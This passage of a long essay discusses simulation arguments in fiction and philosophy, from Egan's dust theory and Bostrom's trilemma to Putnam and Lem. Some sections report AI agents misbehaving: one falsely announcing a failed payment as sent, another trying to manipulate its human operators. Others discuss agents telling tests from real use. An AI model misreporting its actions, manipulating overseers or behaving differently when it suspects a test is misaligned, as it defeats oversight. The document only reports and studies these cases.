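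Paul resists the urge to spin round and catch the room half finished. The program traces light backwards from his simulated eyes to work out what he is about to see, and it models the things behind him only roughly. The scenery in his flat can't appear late, the way the landscape did on the road in Galouye's novel, because the program needs it before it can calculate what he sees next.

### Counting to ten in the wrong order

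The original Durham wants Paul for another experiment, in which Paul counts while the computer changes the way it calculates him. According to the study guide SuperSummary, the computer calculates his state at longer and longer intervals, then in scrambled order, then on processors in many different places. In one run it jumps ten seconds ahead and fills in the missing states backwards, so that in the outer world "nine" comes after "ten". Paul notices nothing and experiences the numbers in their usual order.

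Paul could not have reported anything else. His state at the end of a run follows entirely from his state at the start, so the order of the calculation leaves no trace in his memory. His report has a probability of 1 whether or not the scrambling affected his experience, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds that it did. In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers, Egan agrees that the experiments "prove nothing" and says that Paul realises this too. Paul and Durham carry on in case something surprises them, which Egan admits is arguably irrational.

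On the web page *Dust*, a reader objects that the experiment is also impossible. The computer can't produce Paul's state at ten seconds, including his memories of counting, without first calculating the seconds in which he counted. Egan concedes this and suggests calculating the intermediate states in a disguised form, for instance with the numbers in an unusual code, and using them to find the final state. He left this out of the novel because he thought readers already had enough to follow. But if a disguised calculation can also produce experience, Paul has already counted to ten in the normal order before the scrambled run begins.

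Durham nevertheless builds a theory on the result. He reasons that if Paul's experience holds together when its moments are computed out of order and on different machines, the pattern in the states must connect them. The same pattern could exist among random events, which he calls dust, anywhere in the universe. A mind would then need no computer, and a Copy would carry on after its computer stopped. Farnell (2000), in *Attempting Immortality*, describes this as a universe with no space or time of its own, in which an observer connects the events.

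The experiment gives very little support for this, because a computer still calculated every one of Paul's states, however oddly it distributed them, and nobody tried leaving the computer out. Some readers have told Egan that a series of states can be conscious only if the earlier ones cause the later ones. He replies that, in the dust theory, causation is nothing more than correlations between states.

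Egan's own objection to the dust theory is that our universe is too orderly. If every arrangement of dust that contains an observer were real, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber those in lawful surroundings by billions to one, so we would expect to see chaos around us. Unlike Paul's counting, this test had more than one possible result.

### A world with no possible past

Durham also wants to prove that he is sane. He remembers several lives as a Copy, and after each shutdown he woke to find a different explanation for what he had experienced. In 2050 he offers rich Copies a home in a universe that nobody can switch off, for two million ecus each. The universe is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from the cells around it. He runs it for a minute or two, deletes it, and trusts the dust to continue it.

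He starts the automaton in a "Garden of Eden" configuration, a state that no earlier state could have produced. He argues that if he later finds himself in this universe and can trace its history back to that state, no other history could account for his being there.

Let R be the rule, so that R(F) is the state that follows F. A Garden of Eden is a state G for which no F satisfies R(F) = G. Edward Moore and John Myhill proved that an automaton has such states if and only if it also has two different states, H₁ and H₂, that lead to the same next state:

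R(H₁) = R(H₂)

An inhabitant of that next state cannot tell which of the two states came before it. So any automaton with the kind of beginning Durham wants also has histories that merge, and Durham may be unable to trace his own history back with certainty. The mathematician Yair Glasner pointed this out to Egan, who added the point to his page in 2009.

### The Lambertians prefer their own physics

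In the novel the universe does continue. Seven thousand years later, by the inhabitants' time, it contains a city of immortal Copies and a planet called Lambert, which grew from a design by the programmer Maria Deluca. Insect-like creatures that think in swarms have evolved there. Durham finds that he can no longer pause their world, so he and Maria enter it with some companions to tell the Lambertians who made them.

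The Lambertians reject the explanation because it involves a machine that runs forever, and their science treats infinity as absurd. According to SuperSummary, one team of Lambertians then finds field equations that explain the origin of their world without makers. The Copies' city starts to fall apart, and its inhabitants have to escape into another universe.

The Lambertians do rather well as scientists. Their planet has had consistent physical laws for three billion years, while the visitors come from a patchwork of separate simulations with no physics in common. Hall had a reason to believe Jinx because her story explained things he had already seen go wrong. Nothing has gone wrong on Lambert, so the visitors' story explains nothing that the equations leave out, even though it is true that Maria designed the planet's beginnings. Inhabitants of a world this consistent have no flaws to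 find that would reveal the simulation, and as their science improves, they have less need of makers to explain their world.

Egan goes further and lets the Lambertians' equations destroy the city. He acknowledges that this contradicts the "pure" dust theory, in which any arrangement that contains observers would persist. He wrote the ending to express a dissatisfaction with the theory that he has never managed to make precise. He thinks our universe is more coherent than the theory requires, so something else must be going on.

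### Looking for a grid in cosmic rays

Physicists already simulate very small pieces of the universe. To calculate how quarks behave inside a proton, they replace continuous space and time with a lattice, a regular grid of points. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) imagined such calculations scaled up to a whole universe and asked what its inhabitants could measure if its makers had used a cubic lattice and an early, unrefined version of the method.

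The distance from one point on a cubic grid to the next depends on direction. It is one spacing along an edge, √2 (about 1.41) spacings diagonally across a face, and √3 (about 1.73) through the middle of the cube. A grid also sets a minimum wavelength for particles. Shorter wavelengths mean higher energies, so the most energetic particles are the most likely to reveal the grid.

The most energetic particles known are cosmic rays. Protons with more than about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts, some fifty billion times the energy in a proton's mass, lose energy to the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Ordinary physics predicts that this loss produces the same energy cutoff in every direction. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) explains that if space were a lattice, the cutoff would depend on the proton's direction relative to the grid's axes.

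The known spectrum of cosmic rays already limits how coarse such a grid could be. Beane and colleagues put the inverse of the spacing at 10¹¹ GeV or more, in units that let physicists express a length as an energy. The conversion factor is about 0.2 GeV times a femtometre (10⁻¹⁵ metres), which gives:

spacing ≤ 0.2 fm ÷ 10¹¹ = 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres

That is about a trillionth of the width of a proton. An uneven pattern in the cosmic rays would count as evidence of a grid only if it followed the axes of a cube, since unevenly spread sources can also make rays arrive unevenly. Even a pattern that matched those axes perfectly might only mean that space is grainy, without anyone simulating it.

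Bostrom sees little reason to expect the makers to use such a crude method. He says Beane and colleagues themselves note that human physicists already have improved lattice techniques that remove these effects. A uniform grid across the observable universe would also waste a vast amount of computing. He thinks the makers would more likely use something like generative AI, which could produce plausible impressions for each person from a rough record of their surroundings.

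In 2017, Ringel and Kovrizhin argued that classical computers cannot efficiently simulate certain quantum systems, and some media reported this as proof that we do not live in a simulation. Bostrom gives a similar answer here, that the simulation's makers could use quantum computers or fake the readings.

In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza calculated how much energy a simulation of our world would need and concluded that it is "(nearly) impossible" that we live in one. Bostrom objects that this assumes a comprehensive simulation, when the makers could fill in most details only when somebody was looking. Vazza also considered a low-resolution simulation of the Earth alone, however, and still found that it would need an astronomical amount of energy. Bostrom's other objection, that the makers' universe may have different physics that allows much more powerful computers, is harder to answer.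 Vazza's calculation therefore counts mainly against makers simulating their own past, who would presumably have the same physics as we do.

*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) proposes that we simulate a universe and see whether intelligent life appears in it and wants to do the same. This puts us in Hall's position, trying to learn about our makers by watching our own creations. The experiment assumes that we fully understand physical law. According to the paper, some outcomes would be inconclusive, such as one in which the experimenters had to add the intelligent life themselves.

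### Makers who can edit the witness

Bostrom points out that if an inhabitant noticed an anomaly, the makers could edit that inhabitant's brain or run the world again from a saved point. He thinks this would be easy for them, since our own brains, without any technology, usually keep us from realising that we are dreaming, even when the dream is very strange.

Paul, holding a vegetable knife, supposes that if he killed himself, Durham would run him again from the beginning without the knife. Durham has already rerun the earlier Copies hundreds of times with changes to their surroundings. A Copy in one of these runs would not remember the others.

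If the makers of an artificial world can hide the evidence, a clean test result proves as little as never having seen a glitch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one artificial world in ten has careless makers and the test would certainly expose them, while the makers of the other nine always hide the evidence. A clean result then has a probability of 0.9 in an artificial world and 1 in an ordinary one, so it reduces the odds that the world is artificial by only a tenth. A positive result could be much stronger evidence, but we would get one only if the makers had slipped up or wanted us to know.

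Covering up a published experiment would also take more editing than covering up what one witness saw, because the makers would have to edit every reader, instrument and data file. In Pohl's story, the maintenance crew missed Burckhardt because he was asleep under a boat. Bostrom's makers would presumably not miss anyone that way, since they are superintelligent and have direct access to every simulated brain.

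### Whether a test could end the world

In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene explains the warning he gave in *The New York Times*. He assumes that a civilisation would simulate its ancestors largely to learn how its history might have gone under different conditions. If the simulated people found proof that they were simulated, they might behave in ways that no real population would. The simulation would then lose its value as research, and its makers might shut it down.

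The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Don't Fear The Simulators* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) that every civilisation, including the simulators' own, probably wonders at some stage whether it is simulated. Simulators who panicked each time this happened could never study a civilisation past that stage.

Philosophical arguments about whether we live in a simulation are easier to defend than experiments. Bostrom explains that real and simulated people would follow the same arguments to the same conclusions, so the arguments do not make their histories diverge, whereas an experiment might give them different results. He agrees with Greene that if a test could give a clear answer, we should probably not run it. He thinks trying to hack the simulation is foolish because it can't work, and would be more foolish if it could, like smashing two rocks together in the hope of a nuclear explosion.

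But a real civilisation would build the detectors too. The simulated history would differ from the real one only when the result came in, and the makers could then falsify that one reading and continue their research. The danger Greene describes is therefore greatest if the makers care about their data but cannot or will not fake a measurement. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's claim about editing has less reason to fear the experiment, but also less reason to run it, because the result could be faked.

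### When the model writes the result

Bostrom's imagined makers produce plausible impressions on demand, rather like a language model. Unless a separate program keeps track of the world, the model writes both a character's throw of a stone at the horizon and what the stone hits, as with the woman and her drawer.

The invented figures for Ines and the baker show how strongly the text so far can favour one outcome. Her first observation made it about 33 percent likely that the text was a discovery story. Characters in other stories rarely run such tests, so once she tests the baker the probability rises to:

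0.33 × 0.60 ÷ (0.33 × 0.60 + 0.67 × 0.01) ≈ 0.97

If 90 percent of the tests in discovery stories expose the world as a fake, a model that follows these proportions will expose the baker's world as fake about 87 times in 100. The calculation uses no information about the baker. In generated text, a character's throwing a stone at the sky makes the sky more likely to turn out to be painted canvas, which it wouldn't in life, because the throw is a large part of the model's evidence for what comes next. However, a chat model's tendency to play characters cautiously might make it more likely to write a test that finds little.

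A reader, unlike the character, can check whether the text had determined what was on the horizon by having the model write the result several times, as with the game of twenty questions. If the stone strikes tin in one version and drops into the sea in another, the text had not determined it. Ten identical results would be weaker evidence that it had, because the model may just be much more likely to write one ending.

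Some tests can expose real limits of the model. A character might multiply two twelve-digit numbers in her head and get the answer wrong, or report a hundred throws of a die in which a six rarely comes up. Nobody planned these errors, and a reader with a calculator could find them. They are the closest thing in generated text to the rounding errors that physicists might look for. But if the character checks her own multiplication, the model also writes the check, so it may miss the error.

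### Agents in a town made of code

When ordinary code runs a simulated world, an agent can get a result that its language model did not write. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents, run for up to 15 days. Four of the towns each used one language model, and the fifth used a mixture. The models chose what the agents said and did, while ordinary code kept the map and the accounts and copied the weather from New York. If an agent tries something that the rules do not allow at that moment, the program blocks it "regardless of what the agent reasons or asserts".

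An agent called Genome, for example, tried to send someone a credit, but the transfer failed for lack of funds. Two seconds later, Genome announced that it had sent the credit. In a story without a ledger, the credit would probably have arrived. In the mixed town, agents adopted a welcome protocol for a new resident called Lux and published a letter to the newcomer, but Lux never appeared on the list of residents. The town hall had marked the proposal to create Lux as implemented. Its administrator is also a language model, so even in a coded town, some answers agents receive come from a model.

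These agents could test the edge of their world. They have a tool for walking to given coordinates, and code would determine where an agent ended up if it tried to leave the map. The explorer, one of the ten roles, has instructions to "push boundaries" and test hypotheses about how the world works.

Neither Akkil and colleagues nor *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a report on Emergence AI's website, reports any agent doubting that its world is real. The agents had little to discover, because their instructions begin by telling them they are AI agents in Emergence World and then name the model that powers them.

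The closest case is in Emergence AI's report, in which an agent called Mira began to treat the human operators as experimental subjects and tested whether her posts on the town billboard could manipulate their perceptions. The company describes this as awareness of the simulation's limits that nobody had explicitly programmed. It also says agents recognised that other "worlds" existed and tried to interact with them, but it quotes none of the posts or attempts.

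Mira was a behaviour analyst, instructed to run social experiments to understand and influence other agents. She may simply have extended that job to the people watching. Akkil and colleagues do not repeat the story. They used a language model to screen all 70,489 logged actions for offences such as violence, theft and deception, so the logs could still contain an agent's doubts about its world, if there were any.

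## Reasoning to the conclusion without any glitch

A character can also conclude that her world is artificial without seeing anything wrong with it, by arguing from general facts about knowledge, language or computers. In generated text, if she tests the world instead, for example by throwing a stone at the horizon, the model makes up the result. But the model can't make a bad inference valid by writing it down, so a reader can check her logic without knowing anything about her world.

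### Descartes's demon and the brain in a vat

In his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes asked how he could know that he was not dreaming. One answer, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism*, is that dreams are less vivid and coherent than waking life. Descartes then supposed that an evil demon was deceiving him, and a powerful enough demon could make the deception perfectly coherent. Modern philosophers usually replace the demon with a computer that stimulates the nerves of a disembodied brain, kept alive in a vat, just as a body would. Wright (1992), in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat*, notes that people generally see this as a new example of the same nightmare.

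The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* sets out the reasoning in three steps, which Ines could recite in her kitchen:

1. If I know that the baker sold me a loaf, I must also know that my brain is not in a vat.
2. I have no way of knowing whether my brain is in a vat.
3. So I do not know that the baker sold me a loaf.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is hard to deny, since Ines would have the same experiences in the vat. But that also means the argument gives her no reason to think she is in one. If both hypotheses predict her experiences equally well, then by Bayes' rule those experiences don't change the odds. Someone who began by giving the vat one chance in a million should still give it one in a million.

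Bostrom makes a similar point about an infinite universe, which might contain a few brains in vats somewhere. Perhaps nobody there should put the chance of being one at exactly zero, but as long as far more brains are in skulls, nobody has reason to seriously doubt that theirs is too. A character who moves from "I can't rule it out" to "none of this is real" has skipped a step, though readers of a discovery story may not notice because they expect her to be right.

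### Putnam's reply

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a brain that had always been in a vat could not even think that it was in one. In a simple reconstruction, the argument runs:

1. A word refers to a kind of thing only if its user has some causal contact with that kind of thing, or with things in terms of which the user could describe it. The contact may run through other speakers.
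2. A brain that has spent its whole life in a vat has no such contact with brains or vats.
3. So its words "brain" and "vat" do not refer to brains and vats.
4. My word "brain" refers to brains.
5. So I have not spent my whole life as a brain in a vat.

The brain's words might instead refer to things such as the parts of the computer program that cause its experiences of trees and brains. When it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it would then mean that it is a brain of the kind that appears in its simulated surroundings. That is false, because it is a real brain outside the simulation.

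Putnam had defended the first step with an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have the same things going on in their heads, yet the word "water" would refer to a different liquid for each. What a word refers to therefore depends partly on the speaker's surroundings.

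Critics have concentrated on the fourth step. Someone who seriously wonders whether she is in a vat seems not to know whether her word "brain" refers to brains or to pieces of software. Putnam's defenders answer that "my word 'brain' refers to brains" is true in whatever language she speaks, so she doesn't need to know which language it is. But then someone who supposes that she is in a vat can say it too, which casts doubt on the third step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more modest reading, on which Putnam starts from our ordinary beliefs about brains and language and shows that the vat hypothesis cannot be true if those beliefs are. A sceptic who grants no ordinary beliefs will not accept that starting point.

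The argument also doesn't cover a brain recently put in a vat. Its words would keep their old references, at least for a while, so it could correctly think that it was in a vat. Some philosophers reply that surgeons cannot yet perform the operation, a medical fact that has nothing to do with language. Paul Durham's Copy in *Permutation City* is in much the same position as that brain. His memories come from a man who learned the word "computer" in the outer world, so he can describe his situation correctly.

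Even simulated beings with no such past may escape the argument. Putnam imagined that the machinery around the vats came into existence by chance, so the brains had nobody outside to inherit a language from. In fiction, the makers usually speak the same language as the people they simulate, and may have given it to them.

*Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) applies Putnam's reasoning to the sentence "I am a computer simulation" and concludes that simulated and biological people mean the same thing by it. One reason to agree is that a program is a pattern of steps, and the same pattern can run on any machine. Douglas Hall builds computers and runs simulations on them. When he says he is part of a simulation, he seems to mean the kind of thing he has built, even though his own computers are simulated.

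Thomas Nagel objected that, even if Putnam is right, the sceptic can reword the doubt as "Perhaps I cannot even think the truth of what I am". This version may be more frightening in a story, but it leaves the character with nothing to investigate.

### Counting simulated people

The argument that Nick Bostrom published in 2003 does try to show that something is likely. He starts by assuming that the world is much as science describes it and asks what technologically mature civilisations would do with their computers. They might run "ancestor-simulations", detailed simulations of the history that led to them, containing conscious people. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations that reach maturity, f_I the fraction of those that run ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that each of these runs. For every real history there are then, on average, f_P × f_I × N simulated ones. If all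 the histories contain about the same number of people, the fraction of people who are simulated is:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) ÷ (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

Some invented numbers show how this works. In each row, a civilisation that runs ancestor-simulations runs a million of them.

| Assumption | f_P | f_I | Simulated histories per real one | f_sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no civilisation survives | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
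| Almost no survivor runs simulations | 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| Neither | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Since N could be enormous, f_sim is small only if one of the other two numbers is tiny. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: civilisations like ours almost always die out before maturity, mature civilisations almost never run ancestor-simulations, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. In 2011 he and a co-author published a patch for the formula, which can fail if the civilisations that run simulations had far fewer ancestors than the rest.

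A character who recites all this and announces that she is simulated has left out two of the three possibilities. Bostrom gives the simulation hypothesis only a "substantial probability" and prefers not to name a figure. He says people often tell him that one of the three is obviously true, but they disagree about which.

Chalmers uses a longer list of "sim blockers", reasons why most humanlike beings might not be simulated. One is that conscious simulations may be impossible. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith takes this possibility seriously because he suspects that experience depends on the biology of neurons. Chalmers (2024) replies to him in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*. If we give only a 10 percent chance that conscious humanlike simulations are possible, and only a 10 percent chance that anyone would create many of them, and the two are independent, then the chance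 that most humanlike beings are simulated is still 1 percent. That is far more than most people would give to Descartes's demon.

### From the fraction to a probability

Bostrom needs an indifference principle to get from the fraction to a conclusion about ourselves. If a fraction x of all people with experiences like ours are simulated, and we have no information about whether we are among them, we should believe with probability x that we are simulated.

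The podcaster Joe Rogan spent much of a 2019 interview with Bostrom on the idea that we might come first, before anyone has built a simulation. Bostrom accepts that we might, but simulated people who believe they live in the early twenty-first century would say the same. If everyone in this position guesses that they came first, nearly everyone will be wrong.

Another objection is that the argument undermines itself. Our evidence about computers comes from the world around us, and if that world is simulated, what we observe may not be evidence about the outer world. Bostrom answers that if we are in a simulation, the outer world permits simulations. If we are not, our evidence about computers is sound and the original reasoning applies. Either way, he says, one of his three possibilities is true.

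The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds this answer muddled. The second case assumes that we are not simulated, so nothing that follows within it can make it more likely that we are. He also examines a more basic difficulty with the principle, which is that simulated people would not share our particular evidence. Suppose that our descendants will run millions of simulations of our century. Because records are incomplete, no simulated person will have exactly the books on Carlsmith's shelves. If he draws a map of all of history, including the simulations, he can tell from his books that he is in the original century.

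Carlsmith thinks this escape is too easy. He imagines a scientist who steps into a scanner that will create nine simulated copies of her, identical except for the random specks of light in their visual fields. She would be silly to conclude from a particular speck that she is the original, because every copy could reason the same way from its own specks and be wrong. If the specks don't help her, it is hard to see why books should help anyone else.

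He therefore prefers a version of the argument that starts before any evidence comes in. Suppose we know that the world contains one real twenty-first century and nine simulated ones, and that a certain bookshelf stands in exactly one of the ten. Nothing about the books makes them more likely to be in the real century, so each century has a 10 percent chance of containing the bookshelf. Seeing the bookshelf doesn't favour any of the ten, so its owner should put the chance of living in the real century at 10 percent.

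Carlsmith thinks, though with less confidence, that the same reasoning applies even if humanity passes a law allowing only simulations of squid-people. Such a law would seem to rule out the possibility that humans are simulated. But a world in which humans simulate squid-people has the same structure as one in which some other creature simulates humans, who mistakenly expect to simulate squid-people.

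It is also unclear which possible worlds are similar enough to deserve equal probabilities. He cites an old puzzle about a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Half the cubes have sides of less than six inches if all lengths are equally likely, but only an eighth do if all volumes are equally likely. Both assumptions sound neutral. A character who argues that she is simulated has to make choices of this kind without evidence.

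### Most of what simulated people believe may be true

In these stories, a character convinced by one of these arguments usually looks at her hands, or at her husband, and concludes that they are not real. Chalmers described the reasoning behind such scenes in an earlier essay, *The Matrix as Metaphysics*. He imagines a brain in a vat that believes it is in Tucson and sitting at a desk. On the face of it, these beliefs and most of its others are false.

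Chalmers rejects this conclusion. When people in a perfect simulation talk about desks, they mean the things they sit at and put papers on, which do exist. Those desks are made of computation, as ours are made of atoms. In his view, the simulation hypothesis amounts to the claim that somebody created such a world and that a layer of computing lies beneath its physics. Its inhabitants may not know about the outer world, but that doesn't make their ordinary beliefs false. Chalmers says the machines in *The Matrix* are making a philosophical mistake if they think they have fooled everyone about whether tables exist.

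He allows for exceptions, such as a simulation that contains only one city. Its inhabitants would be wrong about the rest of the Earth, and about their own childhoods if they believed they had grown up elsewhere. But Chalmers doubts that such a simulation would take much less computing power. If a New Yorker comes home with detailed memories of San Francisco, or remembers a long video call with a friend in California, something had to produce the streets and the friend's half of the conversation.

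Some simulations might be tiny, with one person thinking in a room for a few minutes. Even if there were a million of these for every simulation with a billion people, the large simulations would contain a thousand times as many people in total. Chalmers still thinks there is about a one in ten chance that, if we are simulated, our simulation is small.

Makers could also tamper directly with people's memories and reasoning. Chalmers treats this as a separate problem because it can happen with or without a simulation, although code may be easier to alter than brains. Much of the horror in the older discovery stories comes from this kind of tampering. Ragle Gumm and Burckhardt both live in physical towns whose makers tamper with the inhabitants' memories.

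If Chalmers is right, Hall's discovery is less bad for him than he might fear. His office, his job and his friendship with Collingsworth were as real as he thought, and he was mistaken mainly about what everything was made of. But the operator can still erase his world. Chalmers says that people who learned they had an imperfect creator might reasonably have more hope of an afterlife, but also worry more that the world could end suddenly. For a writer, that risk is a better reason for a character to be upset than learning what her husband is made of.

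### Whether a generated character's words refer

The recorded characters described so far rarely argue this way. The podcast hosts and the man in Replica's city were responding to what a person told them, and GPT-3's Victorian lady was responding to a mobile phone. But a model can write the simulation argument at any point in any story, because Bostrom's reasoning is widely discussed online and it needs no plot event to prompt it.

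*Brain in a Vat* (2023) argues that language models are brains in vats, because they learn statistical patterns in text and have no contact with the things it describes. If so, Putnam's third step would apply to a character who says "I am running on a computer". But Putnam's brains also had no contact with English speakers, whereas a language model learns from text written by people who have used computers.

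Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that this may be enough. A person can refer to Aristotle without knowing much about him, because the name has passed from speaker to speaker since his lifetime. The text in a model's training data has the same kind of history. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), the philosopher Koch defended a similar view in 2025, at least for proper names and some other basic terms.

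*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that inheriting a word takes more than a history. According to Saul Kripke, who developed this account of names, the new speaker must also intend to use the word for whatever earlier speakers used it for. Putnam also required such intentions, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out, and whether a language model can have them is still controversial.

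For a character in a story, though, the dispute may matter less than it seems. Galouye's Hall has only fictional intentions, yet readers understand what he means by "simulator" because Galouye wrote in ordinary English for people who speak it. Readers can understand a generated character's sentences in the same way, whether or not the model meant anything by them. "A computer is producing my words" may even be true of the character who says it.

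It is harder to say whom she means by "the people running this". The phrase could refer to whoever fits the description, such as the company that operates the model or the user who asked for the story. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* raises the worry that, without an intention to communicate, there may be no fact about which of two readings of a model's sentence is correct. If a reader generates the next line several times, the character may be talking about aliens in one version and a bored programmer in another.

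### Whether Bostrom would count her

Bostrom's fraction includes people with experiences like ours who live in simulated histories. We don't know whether a generated character has any experiences, and in plain text generation the model doesn't simulate a history around her. It hasn't calculated the street outside Ines's kitchen or the years in which the baker learned his trade. So if we found that most people like us are simulated, neither we nor the character could conclude anything about her from that.

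Ines could instead count the people who deliver speeches about being simulated in the middle of a story. Nearly all of them are invented characters, so she could reason that she probably is one too. This would be a good argument if she could tell that she was in a story. But a model would write much the same speech for a character based on a real philosopher in a realistic novel. Ines's conclusion would be correct, but her reaching it would be no evidence that the model had worked anything out.

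Chalmers's comforting view doesn't fit her well either. It requires each desk and loaf to consist of a computation, and a drawer in plain generated text may have no contents until the model mentions them. Her life is closer to a case that Chalmers doesn't regard as life in a simulation, in which someone lives out a script accompanied by immersive films. The agents in Emergence World have a better claim to true beliefs about their town, because the town's ledger determines whether a payment like Genome's went through.

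### Agents that are tested in copies of their work

An AI agent can have a much stronger reason for doubt than a character in a story. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study agents that know people run simulations of them. They use the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

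Before the agents choose, a device shows them a simulation of themselves playing the same game. If only the real agents see a simulation, this changes nothing, because anyone who sees one knows that they are real and can safely defect. So the device lets the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on down. To stop this from going on forever, it refuses each request with a probability of, say, 1 percent. Each agent then sees the same kind of thing whether it is real or simulated. If p is the probability that the device agrees to run a simulation, an agent about to choose should believe that it is n levels below the real world with probability:

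P(n levels down) = pⁿ × (1 − p)

With p = 0.99, the probability of being real (n = 0) is 1 percent. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each real agent 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 5. Suppose also that both agents cooperate until they see a defection in any simulation, and defect from then on. An agent that defects gains 2 points if it is real, for an average gain of 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 points. If it is simulated, the agents above it will see the defection and defect too, so its real counterpart loses 2 points, for an average loss of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. An agent that cares only about the real result should therefore cooperate.

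An agent can have this doubt whether or not it is conscious. It receives its surroundings as a stream of bits, and a tester can in principle supply the same stream. Kovarik and colleagues point out that developers have long tested simple agents that cannot tell a test from real use, and that such agents "would be justified in having self-locating uncertainty". So an agent could know everything important about the world, including that copies of it are running in tests, and still not know which copy it is. A person who learned that our world was simulated would have to revise far more of their beliefs, and would still know nothing about who made it. Carlsmith's bookshelf doesn't help the agent, because the copies have exactly the same evidence.

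Perfect copies are easiest to make when an agent sees very little. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob each give a trusted third party a program that decides how much to donate to charity, up to $100,000. The programs see only a list of numbers, so they cannot tell whether a particular run counts. If the programs had to pay through their owners' online bank accounts, the tester would need a convincing replica of each bank's system. Gemini 3 Pro noticed a flaw of this kind when the email it had just sent was timestamped two hours ahead.

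How much an agent should doubt that its situation is real also depends on how often such situations occur in tests and in real use. Suppose a model gets a request for a pancake recipe 50 times in tests and 50,000 times from real users. Each time, it should put the chance that it is being tested at about 0.1 percent. Emails like those in Anthropic's blackmail scenario probably turn up far more often in tests than in real offices.

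Ines's case differs from the agent's, even if a language model powers both. The agent may be the copy whose donation goes through, but there is no real Ines whom she might turn out to be.

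## Addressing the makers

A character who believes somebody made her world often tries to contact them. She may ask why the world exists or how long it will last. She may plead, as the detective McBain does in *The Thirteenth Floor* when he asks Jane to leave his world alone. She may bargain, as HAL does when he promises to do better. Or she may say nothing and try to behave in a way the makers will enjoy watching.

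Each approach assumes something different about the makers. A question is useless unless they can hear it and are willing to answer. Pleading works only if they care what happens to her, and bargaining only if they lack something she can supply. Pleasing an unseen audience requires no answer, but she has to guess correctly what the audience likes.

### A maker who listens and does not answer

Stanisław Lem's "Non Serviam" (Latin for "I will not serve") is a review of a book that does not exist. It appeared in Polish in 1971, in a collection published in English as *A Perfect Vacuum*. The imaginary book's author, Professor Dobb, studies "personoids", simulated beings with language and emotions but no bodies, who live inside a computer in a world made entirely of mathematics.

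Dobb's experiment has run for eight years, or at least two thousand by the personoids' reckoning, and has reached the 300th generation. The machine holds only 100 personoids, so from time to time the experimenters have to liquidate the surplus. About once a year they slow the computer down to listen live. Their instruments pick up even what a personoid thinks when alone, so a silent prayer would reach Dobb. The personoids have believed in or argued about a personal creator since the eighth generation, but Dobb has never told them he exists.

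One debate he overhears is about a wager. A personoid called EDAN 197 had argued, like the philosopher Blaise Pascal, that it is always safer to believe in God, since a believer who is wrong loses nothing extra by it and a believer who is right gains eternity. ADAN 300 disagrees:

1. The wager works only if God rewards people for loving and serving him, since merely accepting that the world has a creator would not earn anyone salvation.
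2. An all-powerful God could have made his existence as obvious as that of ordinary objects, and he has not.
3. No just court punishes people for denying something uncertain, so a just God cannot punish unbelievers.
4. Gratitude for being created assumes that existing is better than not existing, but nobody can do a favour to someone who does not exist.
5. The personoids therefore owe their creator nothing, whether love, thanks or blame.

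ADAN also thinks miracles are a bad way for a creator to announce himself, because a miracle looks like a repair, and a perfect world would not need repairs. He bases morality on an agreement among the personoids to treat one another as they wish to be treated, which holds whether or not anybody is watching.

Dobb finds that he cannot refute the argument in his own case. He writes, "I can enlarge their world or reduce it" (English translation quoted in the blog post *Personetics*, 2005), but he denies that this power puts the personoids in his debt. He imagines attaching an afterlife to the computer, where he would reward those who had worshipped him and torture the rest, and says everyone would rightly consider this vile.

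When a colleague suggests telling the personoids about himself, Dobb refuses. He would feel he was waiting for something from them, and he thinks anything they said could only shame him. The electricity bills arrive every quarter, and one day the university will make him switch off the machine. *Personetics* finds Lem ambivalent about what makers owe the beings they create, but Dobb calls it a plain duty to delay the shutdown for as long as he can, and promises to do so.

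Dobb considers contact almost entirely from his own side. The personoids might want to know that their world will stop, even though they could do nothing about it. Pleading would gain them little, since he is already doing what he can and they have nothing to offer the university. But the news might change how they feel about him. ADAN remarks that a creator who was not all-powerful would deserve sympathy and love, then drops the idea because none of the personoids' theologies allows for one. Dobb is such a creator, since he can rewrite the laws of their world but cannot guarantee its electricity.

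### A maker who needs help

In *Crystal Nights* (Egan, 2008), the maker introduces himself to his creations. Daniel Cliff, a billionaire, uses an extraordinarily fast computer to evolve intelligent, crab-like creatures called Phites. He starves hundreds of millions of their tribes to force them to develop language. When he finds them talking about grief, he makes them immortal, but he also stops them from having children because the computer has no room for a growing population. He hopes they will become grateful allies who invent technology for him and eventually make him immortal too.

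Daniel makes contact because he wants an informant. The Phites have redesigned their own brains and adopted a language his software cannot translate, so he can no longer eavesdrop properly. He chooses a Phite who has just built a computer and has joked to friends that such machines might one day contain a whole world. Daniel's software names him Primo.

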